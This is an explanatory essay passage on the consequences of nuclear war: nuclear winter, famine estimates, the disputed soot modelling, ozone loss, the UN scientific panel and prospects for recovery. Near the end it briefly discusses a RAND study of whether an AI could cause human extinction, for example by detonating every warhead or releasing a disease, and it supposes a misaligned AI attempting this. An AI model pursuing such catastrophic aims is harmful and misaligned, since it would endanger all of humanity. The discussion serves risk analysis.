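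An explanation would be harder to believe during a war. If Russia were losing a conventional war and one of its missiles destroyed an American base, a claim that software had malfunctioned would sound like an excuse. Nobody in Washington could examine the software in the time available. The explosions might also kill the leaders or cut the communications that both sides would need to end the fighting.

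These arguments rest on judgement rather than data. Even Martin Hellman's wide estimate of the chance of escalation to full-scale war, 10 to 50 per cent, is not based on direct evidence.

### How nuclear winter would work

Blast, heat and radiation would kill people in and around the targets. A nuclear winter could starve people in countries that no missile hit. *Public health and nuclear winter* defines the term strictly as cooling so severe that winter temperatures occur in summer, but also uses it for milder cooling and for related effects such as reduced rainfall.

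A nuclear explosion over a city gives off enough heat to ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires in the wreckage. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, these fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws air inwards and drives a powerful column of smoke upwards.

How high the smoke rises matters more than almost anything else. In the lower atmosphere, rain and other processes remove soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere, the layer above the clouds, has no rain and mixes only slowly with the air below, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Soot is dark, so it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher.

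Winds would then spread the soot around the world. Less sunlight would reach the ground, land would cool within weeks, and rainfall would decline. Crops would grow more slowly or die of cold. Countries that normally export grain would probably keep it for their own people, and famine would follow in places that depend on imports.

Scientists have seen part of this happen during large forest fires. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere, climbed further as sunlight heated it, and circled the world for months. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war that researchers usually model. They are good evidence that soot rises by itself once it is high enough, but much weaker evidence of how much soot burning cities would send up.

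### How many people could starve

Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known estimates in 2022. Their main result was that more than 2 billion people could die from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of research on the subject. The table shows three of the six scenarios behind these figures. The largest scenario also includes attacks on China, Japan and several European countries.

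| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, small | 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, large | 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Average temperatures over farmland would fall by up to 1.5°C in the smallest war and by nearly 15°C in the largest. For comparison, the whole Earth was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age. The crops in the model would provide 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years after the smallest war, and about 90 per cent fewer three or four years after the largest.

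Xia and colleagues fed the results of a climate model into models of four major crops and of ocean fisheries, and calculated how much food each country would have. They assumed this food would go to as many people as it could keep alive at 1,911 kilocalories a day, and counted everyone else as without food. The last column therefore shows how many people the available food could not support. It forecasts deaths only if people behave as the researchers assumed.

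They assumed that international trade in food would stop, that people would use up stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to animals would go to people. In the 47-million-tonne scenario, there would be enough food for everyone if people instead ate all the crops now grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. That is very unlikely after a nuclear war, but the same harvest could leave anywhere from nobody to 2.5 billion people without food, depending on what governments did. In the largest war, even perfect sharing could not feed everyone.

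Other simplifications could make the estimates too high or too low. Farmers in the model do not switch to hardier crops, and nobody produces food that needs little sunlight. But the model also leaves out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

The largest scenario is also close to a worst case. It uses 4,400 warheads, more than Kristensen and Korda counted as deployed worldwide, though the nuclear powers have thousands more in storage. The largest war in the National Academies study uses fewer than half as many. The study assumes that a country would fire only about 50 per cent of its stockpile and keep the rest to defend itself against others.

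### The dispute over soot

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that research teams disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce and how far it would spread. The main challenge came in 2018 from Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They simulated in detail the fire that one 15-kiloton bomb would start, using a suburb of Atlanta as a stand-in for a city in India or Pakistan, and then calculated the effect of 100 such fires. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it, and they found little lasting effect on the global climate.

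Critics, including Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, objected that no firestorm formed in the simulation because an American suburb contains much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. The Los Alamos team replied that adding more fuel did not change its main conclusion. Both teams use climate models, and they disagree mostly about what happens before the soot reaches the stratosphere.

The National Academies' committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models of its own and did not predict the outcome of any of its four war scenarios. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about the fires that would produce the soot and how societies would cope with the effects. It found that this uncertainty and the lack of data make it impossible to calculate the precise consequences of a given war.

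Researchers do not know how much burnable material modern cities contain or how rubble burns. A blast wave might put out some fires and start others. Existing models often can't predict how high the smoke from an intense city fire would rise, and rain might wash out much of the soot as it rises. The committee recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

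Errors in these estimates multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have overestimated the amount of fuel that burns, the soot that each tonne of fuel produces, and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere, each by a factor of three. Their total would be 27 times too high, and a war that they expected to put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would put up less than 6 million. On Xia and colleagues' figures, that would leave perhaps 300 million people without food, rather than more than 5 billion.

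The errors could also go the other way. Tegmark accepts that these predictions are uncertain, and argues that this is why nobody can claim present arsenals are small enough to guarantee that most humans would survive. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it does not show that most people would die.

Congress also excluded radioactive fallout from the committee's task, so the committee's conclusions do not cover all the harm a nuclear war could do to people far from the targets.

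### What newer research adds

Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which protects the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* that estimates of this damage have grown. In a 2021 simulation, a regional war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot destroyed about 25 per cent of the world's ozone. A 2025 simulation that included chlorine and bromine from burning cities put the loss at about 40 per cent.

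Xu and colleagues calculate that the extra ultraviolet radiation after such a war could cause up to 75,000 additional deaths from skin cancer over a century. In the largest war, the smoke would at first block so much sunlight that deaths from skin cancer would fall. As the smoke cleared, the ultraviolet index in the tropics would rise above 35, more than three times the level that the World Health Organization calls extreme. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that famine would kill far more people than skin cancer. The radiation might do more harm by damaging crops, but nobody has yet quantified that effect, and Xia and colleagues' harvest estimates leave it out.

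The United Nations is preparing its first assessment of the effects of nuclear war since the 1980s. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up a panel of independent scientists. The panel will study the effects on climate, health, farming and the economy over periods from days to decades. It first met in September 2025 and will report in 2027. In November 2026 Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, described the panel's work as still in progress.

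In April 2026 the UN's disarmament chief told diplomats that a nuclear war would have "devastating, even existential consequences" (Nakamitsu 2026, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*). She also said that the Independent Scientific Panel's job was to provide unbiased information and not to be alarmist. The panel has not reported, so "existential" is her judgement and not its finding.

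### Billions of deaths, collapse and extinction

Even in the largest war that Xia and colleagues modeled, more than a billion people would still have food, about as many as were alive in 1800. A war on this scale would be the worst disaster in human history, but some people would survive it.

Whether such a war would also be an existential catastrophe depends on the survivors' ability to rebuild. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting both extinction and a collapse from which society never recovers. Under this definition, a war that killed billions and caused civilisation to collapse would not be an existential catastrophe if people rebuilt it over several centuries.

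ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. They worry more that it would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. A pandemic that today's governments could contain might do far more damage if people were hungry and had no hospitals. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely in this way.

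A 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Its researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, considering nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explains why nuclear weapons would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI could set off every warhead in the world. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to kill everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland with radiation. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

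RAND took the other two routes more seriously. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer regards pandemics as a bigger threat than nuclear war. The Sociable, a technology news site, quotes RAND as calling the mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat", though the researchers were unsure what AI would add to it. They also thought someone determined to wipe out humanity might combine several methods.

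Faulty warning software that started a nuclear war would not be trying to kill everyone, so it would not go on to release a disease or look for survivors in New Zealand. Extinction therefore seems less likely after an accidental war than after a deliberate attempt to cause it, and even a misaligned AI would need a reason to make such an attempt.

RAND's conclusion about explosions is based on fairly simple facts, such as the number of warheads and the area of the Earth. Its conclusion about nuclear winter is less certain because it depends on disputed soot estimates, although the comparison with the asteroid leaves a wide margin for error. The study is about extinction, so it provides little evidence against a permanent collapse.

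### Could the survivors recover?

The best argument for recovery is that the damage would be uneven. In all four of the National Academies' scenarios, the explosions take place in the Northern Hemisphere. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modeled, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people by the end of the second year, but Australia could still grow wheat and New Zealand would suffer less than most. The cold would also ease after about a decade. Survivors would have books and tools, and some would have technical skills, so they would not have to rediscover how to make antibiotics or generate electricity.

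People might also find other things to eat. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the air, using "resilient foods" that people could produce with less sunlight. Common suggestions include seaweed, mushrooms and proteins made by microbes in factories. Those factories would need electricity and spare parts, and the study lists the state of industry, energy supplies and trade among its main uncertainties.

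The same problem affects the countries that would escape the worst of the cold. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand could feed itself, assumes as a worst case that all the country's trade ends, even with Australia. New Zealand would then have to manage without imported fuel, machinery and medicines as well as imported food, possibly while large numbers of refugees arrived. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if a disaster cut off their power and food.

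A second industrial revolution might be harder than the first because miners have already taken much of the coal, oil and metal ore that was easy to reach. The ruins of cities would contain a lot of reusable metal, though. Surviving governments might also fight more wars over food, and if each side had fired only half of its weapons, thousands of warheads would remain.

Past disasters are poor guides to whether humanity would survive a nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Many of their descendants are alive today, which suggests that a population can survive enormous losses. But colonists conquered the land at the same time, so nobody can tell whether the societies they destroyed would have recovered if left alone. No comparable disaster has struck the entire world.

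No one has modelled recovery the way climate and crops have been modelled, so estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe are judgements, even when they come with a number. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of nuclear war causing such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 1,000, compared with one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in ten for unaligned AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins quote his explanation that such figures are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", and add that they include some guesswork. In a 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophes, the median estimate for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 1 per cent. This is ten times Ord's figure, though it covered a slightly shorter period and did not include permanent collapse.

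Ord's figure already includes the chance that a war happens. If the chance of a large nuclear war this century were one in ten, a total risk of one in 1,000 would mean that about one such war in 100 would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. AI faults would account for only part of that total risk, about one in 10,000 if they caused a tenth of all large nuclear wars. But a reader who accepted the same climate models and thought that one collapse in five would be permanent could arrive at a figure many times higher, and no experiment or historical record could prove that reader wrong.
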